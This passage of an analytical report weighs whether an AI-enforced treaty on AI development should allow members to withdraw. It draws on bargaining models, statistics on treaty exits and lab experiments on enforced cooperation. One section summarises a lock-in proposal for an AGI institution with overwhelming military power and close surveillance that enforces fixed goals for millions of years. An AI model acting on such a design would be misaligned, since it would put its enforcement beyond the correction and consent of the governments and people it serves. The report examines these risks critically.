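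In Fearon's model, lopsided deals are harder to enforce because the state with the worse terms is more tempted to cheat. If an AI could enforce these deals, states would have more at stake in bargaining over terms, which would add further to the delay. At a 10% discount rate, raising the difference between the deals from 0.5 to 1 lengthens the average wait from about six months to a year. A long delay could be as bad as a refusal for a treaty meant to slow a race.

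The result depends on the formula's assumption that states can't compromise between the two deals. If they can make any offer, the theory allows anything from immediate agreement to long standoffs. The result also requires enforcement to be good enough to start with, since states that expect every deal to collapse have no reason to bargain seriously.

Fearon finds some support in the history of trade talks. In the Kennedy Round, governments made the decisive concessions in May 1967, just before the American president's authority to negotiate ran out. In case studies, talks also stall over terms more often than over fear of cheating. But Fearon points out that this evidence is biased, because states seldom open serious talks about agreements they don't think they could enforce.

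Rosendorff and Milner reply that escape clauses ease the problem. If a government can get temporary relief later, it has less reason to hold out for perfect terms now. A right to withdraw should have a similar effect, though a state could also threaten to leave unless the others renegotiate.

### What members lose when others can leave

The option example looks at one state's right to leave. The other members have the same right, and that makes the agreement less valuable.

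George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom made the best-known argument for strong enforcement in 1996. Other scholars had observed that states mostly comply with their treaties and that enforcement seems to have little to do with it. Downs and colleagues answered, in Fearon's summary, that states choose how deep to make an agreement and go only as deep as they think they can enforce. States have no reason to cheat on a shallow treaty, which asks them to do roughly what they would have done anyway. But a deep treaty, such as a real cap on AI training, tempts every member that could gain by being the only one to break it. High compliance with shallow treaties therefore doesn't show that a deep one would work without enforcement.

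This is a good argument for strict enforcement, but not for permanent enforcement. An enforcer could punish cheating without leniency and still release a member that has given notice and completed the notice period. The argument for holding states permanently needs a different basis, most plausibly reliance.

Complying with a treaty often requires steps that a state can't undo. Helfer, in *Flexibility in International Agreements*, calls exit clauses a form of insurance that lets more states join and accept deeper commitments, but also warns that states have less reason to invest in a treaty if they fear that their partners will quit. Boockmann and Thurner (2002), in *Flexibility Provisions in Multilateral Environmental Treaties*, argue that terms that are easy to amend can also discourage investment. A state that has already invested in compliance is in a weak position when the others reopen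 the deal, so it may avoid large commitments in the first place. They looked at 400 environmental treaties and supplementary texts and found that the rules had become less flexible since the 1970s. A shift toward treaties that require more irreversible decisions could explain this, though they didn't test that explanation. A state that had dismantled its chip factories for an AI treaty would be badly exposed if its rival then left.

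To include this effect in the ten-year example, suppose free exit makes every member invest less, so that the agreement is worth only *b* a year in the good case instead of 2. With one year's notice, the state expects to gain 8*b* − 4 from signing. It still signs as long as *b* is above 0.5, so free exit would have to remove three-quarters of the good-case benefit before the state refused.

The result changes if states are confident that the agreement will suit them. With a 5% chance of the bad case, an agreement without exit is worth 14, and one with exit is worth 9.5b − 1. The agreement without exit is better once b falls below about 1.6, a loss of roughly a fifth. Ruling out exit therefore suits agreements that need a lot of irreversible investment and are unlikely to turn out badly. An AI treaty would probably need that investment, but it is hard to see how any government could be 95%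 sure of the treaty's effects over ten years.

In two other models, allowing exit also has a drawback, but neither model supports a ban. Huysmans and Crombez describe one by Bordignon and Brusco in which exit clauses can do harm when a union's benefits depend on people believing that it will last. In *International Agreements, Economic Sovereignty and Exit*, the possibility of exit makes it best for states to begin with less cooperation than they would otherwise choose, but never so little that no state would ever want to leave.

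### How long agreements can attract members

In the models discussed so far, permanence helps the states that join but gives them no reason to join. *Participation and Duration of Environmental Agreements* (Battaglini and Harstad, 2016) shows that long agreements can attract members. As in Harstad's climate model, the members punish an absent country by signing only a short agreement. This mechanism depends on what economists call the hold-up problem.

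Suppose a treaty caps emissions but leaves investment in green technology to each country. The caps expire next year, and ten countries will then bargain over new ones. One of them could spend 60 on wind farms that would bring benefits of 100. Because the wind farms would let it cut emissions cheaply, the others would insist that it take on a larger share of the cuts. In Harstad's (2024) version, in *On International Cooperation*, the bargain leaves every country consuming the same amount of energy, whatever each has invested. The country would therefore keep only about 10 of the 100 in benefits, which is less than the 60 it would spend, so it doesn't build the wind farms.

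Every country reasons the same way, so investment can fall below the level it would reach with no treaty. This is partly because each country expects the coming deal to reduce the climate problem anyway. If investment falls far enough, a series of short agreements leaves everyone worse off than no agreement. If the countries instead fix their caps for twenty years before they invest, nobody can demand a larger cut from the builder, so it keeps the full 100 and builds. The problem returns only near the end of the term.

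Letting members choose how long their agreement lasts affects how many countries join. A large group chooses a long agreement to avoid the hold-up problem, while a small group chooses a short one as it waits for more members. If one country's decision determines whether the group is large or small, that country can't benefit from the others' deep cuts for decades by staying out, so it does better by joining. At most three countries join in the standard model of this kind, but many more can in this one.

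This supports long agreements, but it is a poor argument for requiring permanent ones. States feel pressure to join because the members can sign a short agreement if too few states take part. If an AI could enforce only permanent treaties, the members could no longer make that threat.

The mechanism also depends on how fast countries can invest. Eichner and Kollenbach (2023) add a second clean technology that takes less time to put in place. Near the end of an agreement, countries still underinvest in the slow technology but not in the fast one. If the fast one is cheap enough, a short agreement does little harm, so the threat of one is too weak to sustain large-scale participation.

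In an AI treaty, the relevant investments would be those that make restraint less burdensome, such as secure inspection equipment or industries built around permitted models. Nobody has worked out which of these would be slow or expensive enough for the threat to work. If states could make most of these investments in a few months, the case for long AI agreements would have to rest on reliance alone.

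In Harstad's model, a longer agreement postpones the hold-up problem but also commits countries to emission caps that may turn out to be wrong. The best length is therefore shorter when the future is more uncertain. Harstad thinks it would be "rather stupid" to fix caps 500 years ahead.

If the parties can verify the relevant changes and write caps that adjust to them, uncertainty is no longer a reason for an end date, and in Harstad's model the best agreement lasts for ever. An AI system that could reliably measure changes such as how far an outsider had advanced would let negotiators write more of these conditions into a treaty, but it wouldn't help with changes that nobody had thought to include.

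### Enforcement that could last millions of years

Past attempts to make rules permanent have failed because the people running them died, changed their minds or lost a war. In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023) argue that AI could remove these obstacles. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. They claim that once AGI exists, people could build institutions that pursue almost any set of goals for millions of years. One of their examples is enforcing a ban on certain weapons of mass destruction.

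They explain that the institution would store its goals digitally, with error correction and copies in many places, so that no local accident could erase them. When something new came up, it could start a fresh copy of the original AI, which would not have drifted from its purpose, and ask that copy to judge. If the institution also had overwhelming military and economic power, it could watch everyone else closely enough to stop a rival from forming.

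The argument assumes that developers can give AI systems the intended goals, and that most of the world's economic and military powers agree to create and arm the institution. Finnveden and colleagues consider the storage and defence parts solid and the prevention of drift somewhat less certain. They argue that such an institution is feasible but don't claim that it is likely.

A longer horizon increases both the possible gains and the possible losses. If the payoffs in the ten-year example continued for a century, the state would expect −40 without an exit and 156 with one. But a state that put the chance of the bad case at one in ten would expect 80 even without an exit, so permanence would give it more reason to join.

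That calculation assumes the state knows after one year how the agreement will turn out in every later year. Over a long period, it makes more sense to assume a good agreement can turn bad. Suppose the agreement starts at +2 a year, and each year there is a 1% chance that it switches permanently to −10. A state with no right to leave gains on average from each of the first 18 years and loses on average from every year after that. It would agree to a term of at most 36 years. With a right to leave on one year's notice, an agreement with no end date is worth 178 to it.

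The result depends on how heavily a government discounts the future. A government that values next year's benefits at 97% of this year's would expect −34 from the permanent agreement without exit, so it would refuse. One that values them at only 90% would expect +9 and sign, because most of the loss falls in later years, which it discounts heavily. Irrevocable enforcement might therefore attract the governments that care least about the future, even though their successors would be bound by it.

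Permanence also has advantages. It leaves no final period in which the hold-up problem returns. A state that expects to fall behind can accept a deal today without fearing that its rival will abandon the agreement after growing stronger. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that rivals could jointly design AI systems that embody a compromise and give them the means to enforce it, which would solve a commitment problem that states have never overcome.

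But a state gets most of these benefits early. If it values each year at 95% of the one before, the first fifty years provide 92% of the value of a benefit that lasts forever. In the example where the agreement may turn bad, such a state expects about +6 from a fifty-year term without exit and slightly less than zero from a permanent one.

### Enforcement that all the parties can end together

The two options compared so far are letting each state leave on its own and allowing no exit. A third is to bind each member individually but let the members end the treaty together, as the Vienna Convention already allows. How much this protects them depends on whether they tend to gain or lose from the treaty at the same time.

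Suppose that in the original ten-year example, the members can end the treaty with a year's delay if they all agree. If the treaty turns out badly for everyone, they end it, and the state loses 20 instead of 100. If it turns out badly for this state alone, the others refuse to end it, and the state loses the full 100. If *s* is the share of bad cases in which everyone else wants out too, the state's expected gain from signing is 16*s* − 4, so it signs if *s* is above one quarter.

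A danger that the enforcer created, such as a fault that shut down power stations in every member state, would count as shared. An outsider's sudden progress might too. A shift in power between the members would not, because the state that gained from it would want to keep the treaty. If two members' fortunes are independent, s is 0.2 and the state still narrowly refuses to join. With three members, s falls to 0.04 because both of the others would have to want out. Joint termination therefore protects a state less as the membership grows.

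The unhappy state could offer to pay the others to let it leave. In a two-member treaty, it loses 10 a year while its partner gains 2, so any payment between those amounts leaves both better off. If the partner accepts the lowest payment, the state would expect 8.8 from signing, nearly as much as it would with a right to leave. With five contented partners, their combined gain equals the state's loss, so no payment could leave everyone better off. Huysmans and Crombez also report doubts that governments could manage such a renegotiation politically, which is one reason they give for agreeing on exit terms in advance.

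Irrevocable enforcement removes even this protection, so the state in the example is back at −4 however closely the members' fortunes move together. In return, the members can commit to promises and threats that they would all later want to withdraw, which has some value in theory. In Harstad's model, countries can be better off if they commit beforehand not to negotiate a short agreement, but they all want to negotiate once they have made their investments. A threat to end a treaty if anyone leaves has the same weakness, because the remaining members would rather keep the treaty. A powerful member would also gain nothing by bullying the others into voting for termination if no vote could succeed.

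These advantages are narrow compared with the risk of trapping every member in an agreement that none of them wants. Even Finnveden and colleagues, who argue that near-permanent institutions are feasible, think it may be better for an institution to allow change through a few approved routes, such as democratic voting, and resist all other change. They also point out that founders needn't decide everything at the start, since they could make an institution stable for a few decades and extend it as they became surer of what they wanted. A treaty built this way would leave the decision about permanence to governments that had already experienced AI enforcement.

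## Treaty statistics: who joins, who leaves and what happens next

The formal models predict that drafters will require longer notice where members have more to gain by leaving, that a right to leave will persuade more states to join, and that one exit can lead to others. Political scientists have tested versions of these predictions on hundreds, sometimes thousands, of real treaties. Where those treaties were enforced, governments did it, so the statistics are better evidence about how states treat exit than about how they would treat an AI enforcer.

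### How treaties let states leave

Nearly all treaties offer some way out. Koremenos (2016), in *Escape clauses and withdrawal clauses*, examined a random sample of 234 agreements registered with the United Nations and found that 70% have a withdrawal clause and 19% have an escape clause. Only 13, about 6%, have no withdrawal clause, escape clause or end date.

Treaties without an exit clause rarely prohibit withdrawal expressly, and Helfer (2019), in *Taking Stock of Three Generations of Research on Treaty Exit*, knew of no international instrument that does. A 1934 agreement that Helfer cites, covering the American lease of Guantanamo Bay, comes close. The lease continues until both countries agree to change it or the United States abandons the base, so Cuba can't end it alone. Irrevocable enforcement would go further, because the two governments couldn't end it even by agreement.

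Some exit clauses let a state leave at any time, and others only after a fixed number of years or at set intervals. Under the 1949 Geneva Conventions, withdrawal normally takes effect one year after a state gives notice, but a state at war remains bound until peace. States have therefore already accepted a rule that delays withdrawal the longest when it would do the most harm.

Some treaties also bar members from giving notice of withdrawal for a set period after the treaty enters into force. The Paris Agreement bars notice for three years and then requires a year's notice, so the American exit announced in June 2017 took effect only in November 2020.

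Koremenos and Nau (2010), in *Exit, No Exit*, studied 86 agreements and found longer notice periods in those with an enforcement problem, where members gain by breaking the rules. This fits the notice model, in which the period has to be long enough to remove most of the leaver's head start. Helfer reports that Koremenos's later work found longer waiting periods in agreements with a commitment problem, where a government may later want to abandon a promise it now wants to make. An AI treaty would have both problems, so on this evidence drafters would choose both a long notice period and a waiting period. But 86 agreements is a small sample, and the correlation doesn't show whether the periods drafters chose worked.

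Most international organizations also require the usual six to twelve months' notice, according to *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2026). Finke's four months would be unusually short by that standard.

Some states want to bind their treaty partners for longer than others do. *Never Let Me Go* (Huikuri and Shim, 2024) examines the exit clauses of 2,536 investment treaties, in which two countries promise to protect each other's investors. For each treaty, it calculates an "effective commitment period", the number of years the treaty would stay in force if a party gave notice the day after ratifying it. Some of these treaties allow exit at any time, while others bind both parties for five years to several decades. The strictest allow exit only during a set window and renew automatically if a government misses it.

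Democracies that export capital tend to have longer commitment periods in their treaties with less democratic partners. In Huikuri and Shim's explanation, a democratic exporter wants to bind the host government, but the same terms bind the exporter, which can't be sure what its next government will want to regulate. It therefore accepts a long commitment when it trusts the partner least. They find no such pattern when the exporter is an autocracy.

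The United States would face a similar dilemma in an AI treaty with China, because it would want China firmly bound but would want to be able to leave itself. The exporter usually has more influence over the terms of an investment treaty, but neither Washington nor Beijing could expect to dictate the terms of an AI treaty to the other.

In *Insuring the weak*, Daßler, Heinkelmann-Wild and Huysmans studied international organizations founded between 1945 and 2014 and found that exit clauses were more common in those that decide by majority or weighted vote than in those that require unanimity. They argue that a state without a veto could be outvoted after joining, so it asks for a right to leave as insurance. If a majority of members could tighten an AI treaty's limits or rewrite the enforcer's instructions, the minority would have the same reason to ask for an exit clause.

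### Why a useful clause can look useless

Comparing withdrawals from treaties with long and short notice periods is misleading, because negotiators don't assign notice periods at random. If Koremenos and Nau are right, negotiators put the longest ones in the treaties that members are most tempted to leave.

Suppose negotiators write 200 treaties, 100 safe and 100 risky. With a short notice period for withdrawal, 10% of the safe treaties and 40% of the risky ones would lose a member. A long notice period halves both rates, to 5% and 20%. The negotiators can tell which treaties are risky, so they put long notice periods in 80 of the risky ones and 20 of the safe ones.

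| Notice | Risky treaties that lose a member | Safe treaties that lose a member | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 16 of 80 | 1 of 20 | 17 of 100 |
| Short | 8 of 20 | 8 of 80 | 16 of 100 |

Long notice periods prevent half of all exits, but because of a selection effect, the last column alone makes them look useless or even slightly harmful. Researchers can adjust for measurable differences between treaties, such as subject or size, but not for what the negotiators knew and never wrote down.

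Selection also happens before a treaty exists. Governments may give up on the hardest problems without signing anything, and states that dislike a treaty's terms can stay out of it. The statistics on joining are the most distorted as a result.

### Who joins

*How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement signature preferences* (Peacock, Morin and Tremblay-Auger, 2020) examines which of 619 environmental agreements states signed between 2004 and 2014. Its statistical network model accounts for the way states' decisions depend on one another. States were more likely to sign agreements with relatively long notice periods.

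This can be consistent with the option model, in which every extra year of notice made signing less attractive, because that model considers one state's right to leave and holds the others' behaviour fixed. A long notice period also binds the other states. In an environmental treaty, where each member worries that the others will free-ride, that reassurance may be worth more than the lost flexibility. Members of an AI treaty would have the same worry, more strongly.

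The finding is fragile, however. Peacock and colleagues note that agreements with long notice periods are "few and far between". Signing is also a weaker step than ratifying, which usually makes a treaty binding, although Peacock and colleagues used ratification as a check. Negotiators may also have reserved long notice for treaties that were attractive for other reasons.

Peacock and colleagues also found that a state is more likely to sign an agreement if it has already signed others with the same type of withdrawal clause. They suggest that the same experts advise a government on many treaties and tend to approve what they approved before, partly to justify their earlier advice and partly because people come to like what they have seen often. The study can't separate these two explanations. Either would help a draft that borrows its exit clause from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, as Scher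 and colleagues' does, but wouldn't help a clause on automated enforcement, because no government has ever signed one.

The most direct evidence on whether enforcement deters states from joining treaties comes from Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues (2013), in *Is there a “Depth versus Participation” dilemma in international cooperation?* They examined more than 200 environmental treaties open to every country to see which features went with more ratifications. They expected monitoring and enforcement provisions to discourage ratification, since governments tend to see both as threats to their sovereignty, but found no significant effect. Specific obligations, such as numerical targets, did reduce participation. Dispute settlement procedures increased it, and so did assistance, such as the fund that helps poorer countries phase out chemicals that damage the ozone layer.

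Taken at face value, this is encouraging for an AI treaty. States would object more to the cap than to the inspectors, and members could offset that objection by offering something in return, perhaps access to advanced models. Bernauer and colleagues call the findings "moderately good news" but concede that negotiations on some of the hardest problems may never produce a treaty.

But we can't infer from the result how states would react to an AI enforcer that they couldn't escape by refusing to comply, because governments could disobey every treaty in the sample. Accepting an enforcement clause carries little risk if the worst it can lead to is criticism or the loss of some benefits. States may have ignored these clauses when deciding whether to ratify because they expected to be able to ignore them afterwards.

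Investment treaties come somewhat closer. They typically let a foreign investor take the host government to arbitration, and claims have sometimes reached billions of dollars. Helfer notes that many of these treaties keep protecting existing investments for ten to twenty years after a party terminates them. Poorer countries nonetheless signed them eagerly, hoping to attract investment. According to Huikuri and Shim, many learned what the treaties could cost only when investors began to sue. Governments unilaterally ended 176 investment treaties between 1995 and 2021, and India ended 75 of those.

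Fairly strong enforcement didn't stop states from joining, apparently in part because they underestimated it. Governments might make the same mistake about an AI enforcer. India could at least stop new investors from gaining protection, and a government that loses an arbitration can still refuse to pay and accept the consequences. If the AI's enforcement were irrevocable, a government that had misjudged the treaty would have no remedy.

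### Who leaves

How often states leave treaties depends heavily on what counts as leaving. Helfer counted 1,547 withdrawals from multilateral treaties and 32,021 ratifications between 1945 and 2004, or about one exit for every 21 ratifications. From 1975 to the end of that period, a state left a treaty every ten days on average. But only 191 (3.5%) of the 5,416 multilateral treaties concluded after 1945 had ever lost a member.

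Schmidt, in *Damaged Relations*, found only 572 exits between 1945 and 2010 against 74,255 ratifications, about one for every 130. The two researchers used different sets of treaties, but much of the gap probably comes from their definitions. Schmidt counts only cases where one state leaves while the others remain bound, and excludes coordinated departures. Helfer's total includes what he calls "housekeeping", such as a foreign ministry clearing out obsolete treaties or a state dropping an old convention because it has ratified the new version. But it excludes bilateral treaties, treaties with no exit clause and withdrawal notices that states cancelled before they took effect.

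Neither count suggests a general move away from treaties. In Helfer's data, exits increased after the Second World War, but at most about as fast as ratifications. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas find no rising trend in withdrawals from international organizations. They count 387 between 1914 and 2022, or three to four a year worldwide. Headline figures can overstate withdrawals. In January 2026 the United States announced that it would leave 66 international bodies, but only a handful were formal intergovernmental organizations, and some, such as the United Nations University, have no member states.

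Exit rights can matter even though few states withdraw. In the model by Daßler and colleagues, the majority avoids exploiting weaker members because it knows they could leave. The exit clause then protects those members even if nobody uses it, so a count of withdrawals would not measure this effect.

States that do leave organizations tend to have policies that differ from those of the other members, and they tend to be losing power. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas explain that a declining state will have less influence next year than it has now, so it has a reason to press for a decision now, while a rising state can wait. In an AI treaty, this would make a member that is falling behind a likely candidate to leave while its departure still worries the others.

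Some researchers find no sign that states are more likely to leave organizations with tough enforcement. Others disagree about whether organizations with more authority lose more members, which is a closely related question. Selection is a problem here too, since a government that feared tough enforcement might never have joined. An organization that can suspend a member's vote or cut off its funding also has far less power than one that can switch off a member's data centres.

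Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas regard withdrawal mainly as a bargaining move by a state that has failed to change an organization from within. By one estimate they give, governments carry out only about 10% of their threats to leave. Some governments give formal notice, win concessions and cancel the notice before it takes effect, which the Vienna Convention allows. About half of those that leave later rejoin.

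This is a strong reason to keep the notice period reversible. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, a state that changed its mind in month eleven might already have destroyed its large chip clusters. Having to give them up would discourage governments from giving notice as a bluff, but it would also remove their main reason to reconsider. Sealing the chips until the last day would keep withdrawal reversible, but the other members would have to trust the seals.

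### What happens to the organization

Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2024), in *When do member state withdrawals lead to the death of international organizations?*, tracked 532 organizations from 1909 to 2014. They counted an organization as dead if it fell below three members, held no full meeting for ten years or dissolved its headquarters. By this definition, 136 died. About 13% of withdrawals were eventually followed by the organization's death.

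That percentage can't show whether the withdrawals did any damage, because organizations also die when no member has left. The paper therefore uses a survival model, a method medical researchers use to compare how long patients live. The model estimates how much an announced withdrawal changes the risk that an organization dies in the following year, after adjusting for its size, region, purpose and other features. The table converts these estimates into multiples of the risk without a withdrawal.

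| Withdrawal | Risk of death | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| By any member | 1.6 times | 0.4 to 6.4 |
| For each additional 10% of members leaving | 1.2 times | 0.7 to 2.1 |
| By a founding member | 5.3 times | 1.4 to 19.6 |

Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas conclude that withdrawals in general don't shorten an organization's life. In an earlier draft, they had found that one in six withdrawals was followed by the organization's death, and that the risk rose as more of the members left. In the published article, they no longer find a significant effect of either one exit or several.

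But the ranges are very wide. The data are consistent with a single exit cutting the risk of death by more than half or multiplying it by six. The estimates rest on few cases, because only 7% of the deaths, around ten organizations, came after any withdrawal. Druzin's cascade would be most likely when more than 30% of the members leave, but such departures are rare. It is safer to conclude that organizations usually survive an exit than that exits do no harm.

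The result for founding members is clearer, but their withdrawal may reflect an organization's decline rather than cause it. The United States and Brazil left the International Tin Council in 1982, when new technology was already reducing demand for tin, and the council ended in 1990. It would probably have failed even if both had stayed.

The exit of an economically powerful member seems to have the opposite effect. Of the 51 organizations that lost one, only five died, and the model estimates that such an exit cuts the risk of death in the following year almost to zero. An estimate that extreme usually means that no organization in the group died in that year, so it shouldn't be taken literally. The paper suggests that a powerful state's exit can lead the remaining members to reform or cooperate more closely, and that many powerful states return. It also finds that organizations survive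 longer when the state that left rejoins. Part of that link is automatic, because a state can only rejoin an organization that still exists.

The United States and China would be both founders and powerful members of an AI treaty, so these two findings lead to opposite conclusions. It may be more useful to look at the five organizations that died. Three were commodity organizations, which tried to support prices by limiting supply. One, the International Bauxite Association, dissolved after Australia, which mined 30% of the world's bauxite, announced in 1991 that it would leave. A cap on AI training similarly depends on the largest producers holding back, and the others can't make up for one that stops doing so. But governments were turning against commodity controls at the time, which is another possible explanation.

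The sample also leaves out the case that matters most for AI. It includes only organizations with at least three members, and it excludes two small ones that a withdrawal would have ended by definition. An agreement that depends on two powers is much closer to those two than to a body with fifty members. Survival is also a low standard, because a treaty could stop restraining anybody and still count as alive for years if its members kept meeting.

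Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas find that most exits are isolated. But a powerful state's exit makes others more likely. After Britain left the UN Industrial Development Organization in 2012, eight more countries left over the next five years, though the organization survived. Those countries may have been following Britain, or they may have shared its complaints. An enforcer that could quickly confirm that the remaining members were still complying might reduce departures by countries following another state, but not departures caused by shared complaints.

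### What happens to the state that leaves

A state that leaves a treaty lawfully still faces consequences. Schmidt studied 222 cases in which a state was the first to leave a multilateral treaty, excluding later exits because the other members might have expected them. The study compares how willing members and non-members of the treaty were to make agreements with the leaver before and after the exit. If members became less willing and non-members didn't, the exit is a plausible cause.

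In the seven years after a state left a treaty, its former treaty partners ratified 7.9% fewer agreements with it. Non-members showed no similar reaction. The drop was larger when the exit attracted more public attention. After withdrawals from security and economic treaties, it also spread to agreements on other subjects. An AI treaty would probably count as a security treaty, and its members would certainly notice a withdrawal.

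Schmidt argues that partners react this way because they experience the broken commitment directly and suffer its consequences. When France left an agreement on the status of NATO forces in 1966, its allies tried to punish it even though they had known about its plans. This complicates Daßler and colleagues' view that a lawful exit leaves a state's reputation for compliance unharmed. Partners may accept that the departing state followed the rules and still be less willing to deal with it.

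The comparison assumes that members and non-members would have treated the leaver alike if it had stayed, which nobody can fully check. States often leave because they have already drifted away from the other members, and that drift alone could reduce later cooperation. Schmidt points out that if drift were the whole explanation, cooperation should usually start to fall before the announcement. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas cite a similar result by Bakaki and Böhmelt, who found that states leaving economic organizations became less likely to make bilateral trade agreements the following year.

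A loss of 7.9% would matter to a government undecided about an ordinary treaty, but it would hardly deter one that expected to gain a lasting lead in AI. The loss also wouldn't affect the leaver's relations with countries outside the treaty, which could keep selling it chips and equipment. Members could strengthen the deterrent by bringing the countries that make those chips into the treaty, whether or not an AI enforced it.

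## Laboratory experiments: do people join groups whose rules are enforced automatically?

Treaty statistics can't show how governments would treat an enforcer they couldn't defy, but economists can create such an enforcer in a laboratory. When a player joins a group with a binding rule, the software takes the player's contribution, and the player can't withhold it.

### The public-goods game

Most of these experiments use a public-goods game, in which each player keeps money or pays it into a pot that benefits everyone. Kosfeld, Okada and Riedl (2009), in *Institution Formation in Public Goods Games*, gave each of four players 20 points a round. Each point in the pot paid 0.4 points to every player, whether or not they had contributed. A player who contributed a point therefore lost 0.6 points, while the group as a whole gained 0.6.

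If nobody contributed, each player ended the round with 20 points. If everyone contributed everything, each ended with 32 (0.4 × 80). If three contributed everything and the fourth contributed nothing, the three ended with 24 and the fourth with 44. In groups with no enforcement, the average contribution fell from 12.4 points in the first round to 0.7 in the twentieth.

Other groups could set up an organization at the start of each round. Players first said whether they were willing to join. The volunteers then learned how many others had come forward and voted on whether to go ahead, and a single no was enough to stop it. If they went ahead, the software put all of each member's 20 points into the pot, while outsiders contributed what they liked. The organization cost its members 2 points between them. Assuming that outsiders contribute nothing, the payoffs are:

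| Members | Each member ends with | Each outsider ends with |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 20 |
| 2 | 15 | 36 |
| 3 | 23.3 | 44 |
| 4 | 31.5 | – |

Barrett's theory of treaties predicts three members and one free rider, since three is the smallest number that makes the organization worthwhile.

### People accept enforcement if nobody stays outside

The players behaved differently. Kosfeld and colleagues ran this version and a second one, in which each point in the pot paid 0.65 to every player, with 44 students in each. Players volunteered about 79% of the time across both versions, but an organization went ahead in only 43% of rounds in the first and 61% in the second. Most of the organizations that went ahead included all four players.

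When only three players volunteered in the first version, they went ahead just 23% of the time. They lost little by refusing, because players in groups without an organization still contributed 4.2 points each on average. That left a player with about 22.5 points, compared with 23.3 for a member of a three-player organization. In the second version, refusing meant a larger loss (33.6 points instead of 38.3), yet groups of three volunteers still refused 63% of the time. The most likely reason is that the player who stayed out would have ended with 59 points.

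When all four volunteered, they formed the organization 69% of the time in the first version and 91% in the second. The option of forming an organization more than doubled average contributions in the first version, from 5.0 points to 10.6. In the second, average contributions rose from 12.4 to 14.1, but this difference could have been due to chance.

In a further experiment with 52 students, members could withhold their points but lost more than they gained by doing so. The students took longer to learn the game, but Kosfeld and colleagues found no other significant difference. If this holds for states, they may be about as willing to join an agreement whose AI enforcer reliably penalizes breaches as one whose enforcer blocks them, as a chip lock would.

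However, each organization lasted only one round, so a player who regretted joining could stay out the next time. In treaty terms, it had a very short sunset clause. The high rate of volunteering is therefore evidence that people will accept strict enforcement for a while, but not that they would accept it irrevocably.

### Larger groups

Players in a group of ten have more room to leave the burden to others. In *Not It*, McEvoy gave groups of this size 60 seconds to form a coalition, while players saw a running count of decisions to join or refuse. The coalition took effect only if enough players joined to make it worthwhile for its members. After that, no member could leave, so the experiment tests refusal to join, not withdrawal.

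| | Cheap version | Expensive version |
|---|---|---|
| Members needed | 3 | 6 |
| Each member's payoff at that number | 10 | 11 |
| Each outsider's payoff at that number | 17 | 26 |
| Payoff with no coalition | 8 | 8 |
| Coalitions that formed | 96% | 62% |
| Average members when one formed | 4.3 | 6.2 |

In the low-cost version, most of the first players to decide joined. In the high-cost version, at least half of the players in each of the first four positions refused, which left the others to choose between bearing the cost themselves and having no coalition. A fifth refusal made the coalition impossible. McEvoy can't tell whether players misjudged how many refusals would still allow a coalition or deliberately gave up 3 points to stop others from gaining 18. Either would be a problem for an AI treaty that required a lot of its members and little of outsiders.

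Dannenberg, Lange and Sturm (2010), in *On the Formation of Coalitions to Provide Public Goods*, tested whether a less demanding agreement attracts more members. They divided 500 students into groups of ten, and each group played ten paid rounds under one of five rules. Each additional token a player contributed cost more than the last. A purely selfish player would give 5 tokens, but the group would earn the most if everyone gave 50.

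| Rule | Average members | Average contribution |
|---|---|---|
| No coalition | – | 12.3 |
| Software sets the amount that is best for the members | 3.5 | 12.1 |
| Software sets half that amount | 3.2 | 8.5 |
| Members propose minimums and the lowest binds them | 5.1 | 14.8 |
| As above, but everyone must take part | 10 | 22.1 |

Halving the required contribution attracted no additional members. This contradicts the model being tested, in which lower requirements attract enough extra members to make up for the smaller contributions. Letting members set the minimum contribution themselves raised average membership from about a third of the group to half.

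The membership figures are far below the 79% who volunteered in Kosfeld and colleagues' experiment. The games differ in several ways, including group size. One difference that bears directly on treaty design is that Kosfeld's volunteers could still vote no after learning how many others had come forward, whereas under the software-set rules a player who joined had to pay however few others joined. When members proposed the minimum, they could propose very little if few had joined, which Dannenberg and colleagues suggest made joining less risky. An AI treaty could offer similar protection by taking effect only after named states had joined, or by setting the training cap only once the membership was known.

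That protection weakens the agreement, because the least ambitious member sets the minimum contribution. The larger the coalition, the further its minimum fell below what would have been best for its members. About 65% of members' contributions were exactly at the minimum. Players were also less likely to join after a round with a strict minimum. *Participation and Commitment in Voluntary Coalitions to Provide Public Goods* (Dannenberg, Lange and Sturm, 2014), the published version of the study, describes this as a trade-off between participation and commitment.

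Who pays for enforcement may also matter. Dannenberg and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by McEvoy and others in which coalition members could break their promises unless they paid for an outside enforcer. Contrary to theory, having members finance enforcement lowered average contributions.

Refundable deposits, like those Druzin proposed for treaties, need a less powerful enforcer than software that takes contributions directly. Cherry and McEvoy (2013), in *Enforcing Compliance with Environmental Agreements in the Absence of Strong Institutions*, tested them in a game where members pay a deposit and then decide what to contribute. In the four-player game above, a member who secretly kept all 20 points would gain 12, so any deposit above 12 would make complying the better choice. A member could still break the agreement by giving up the deposit, but couldn't if the software took the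 contribution directly.

### Commitments that players can't take back

Other experiments leave out the decision to join and vary whether players can reverse what they have promised. In *Incremental Commitment and Reciprocity in a Real-Time Public Goods Game* (Kurzban, McCabe and colleagues, 2001), 50 students played ten rounds in groups of five. Each round lasted 90 seconds, and players could watch one another's contributions change. In half the groups, players could raise or lower their contributions until time ran out, while in the other half they could only raise them.

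Contributions fell over the ten rounds when players could take them back and stayed fairly stable when they couldn't. The overall difference wasn't statistically significant, which is unsurprising with five groups per condition.

Two related experiments by Goren, Kurzban and Rapoport suggest the same thing. In both, a group received a benefit only if enough members contributed. McEvoy reports that groups succeeded in 89% and 82% of rounds in two sessions where contributions were irrevocable. They succeeded in 74% and 72% of rounds in the later experiment, *Revocable commitments to public goods provision under the real‐time protocol of play* (Goren 2004), which let players withdraw at any time during the round. The two conditions come from separate studies, so something other than the right to withdraw could explain the gap.

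In those games, a commitment expired within minutes. *More frequent commitments promote cooperation, ratcheting does not* (Gallier, Ockenfels and Sturm, 2024) tested commitments that carried over from one round to the next. In the experiment, 368 students played in groups of four for five rounds, and each player had 100 tokens per round. Under a "ratchet" modelled on the Paris Agreement, no player could contribute less than in the round before. The experiment separately varied whether players made each round's contribution all at once or built it up in five steps.

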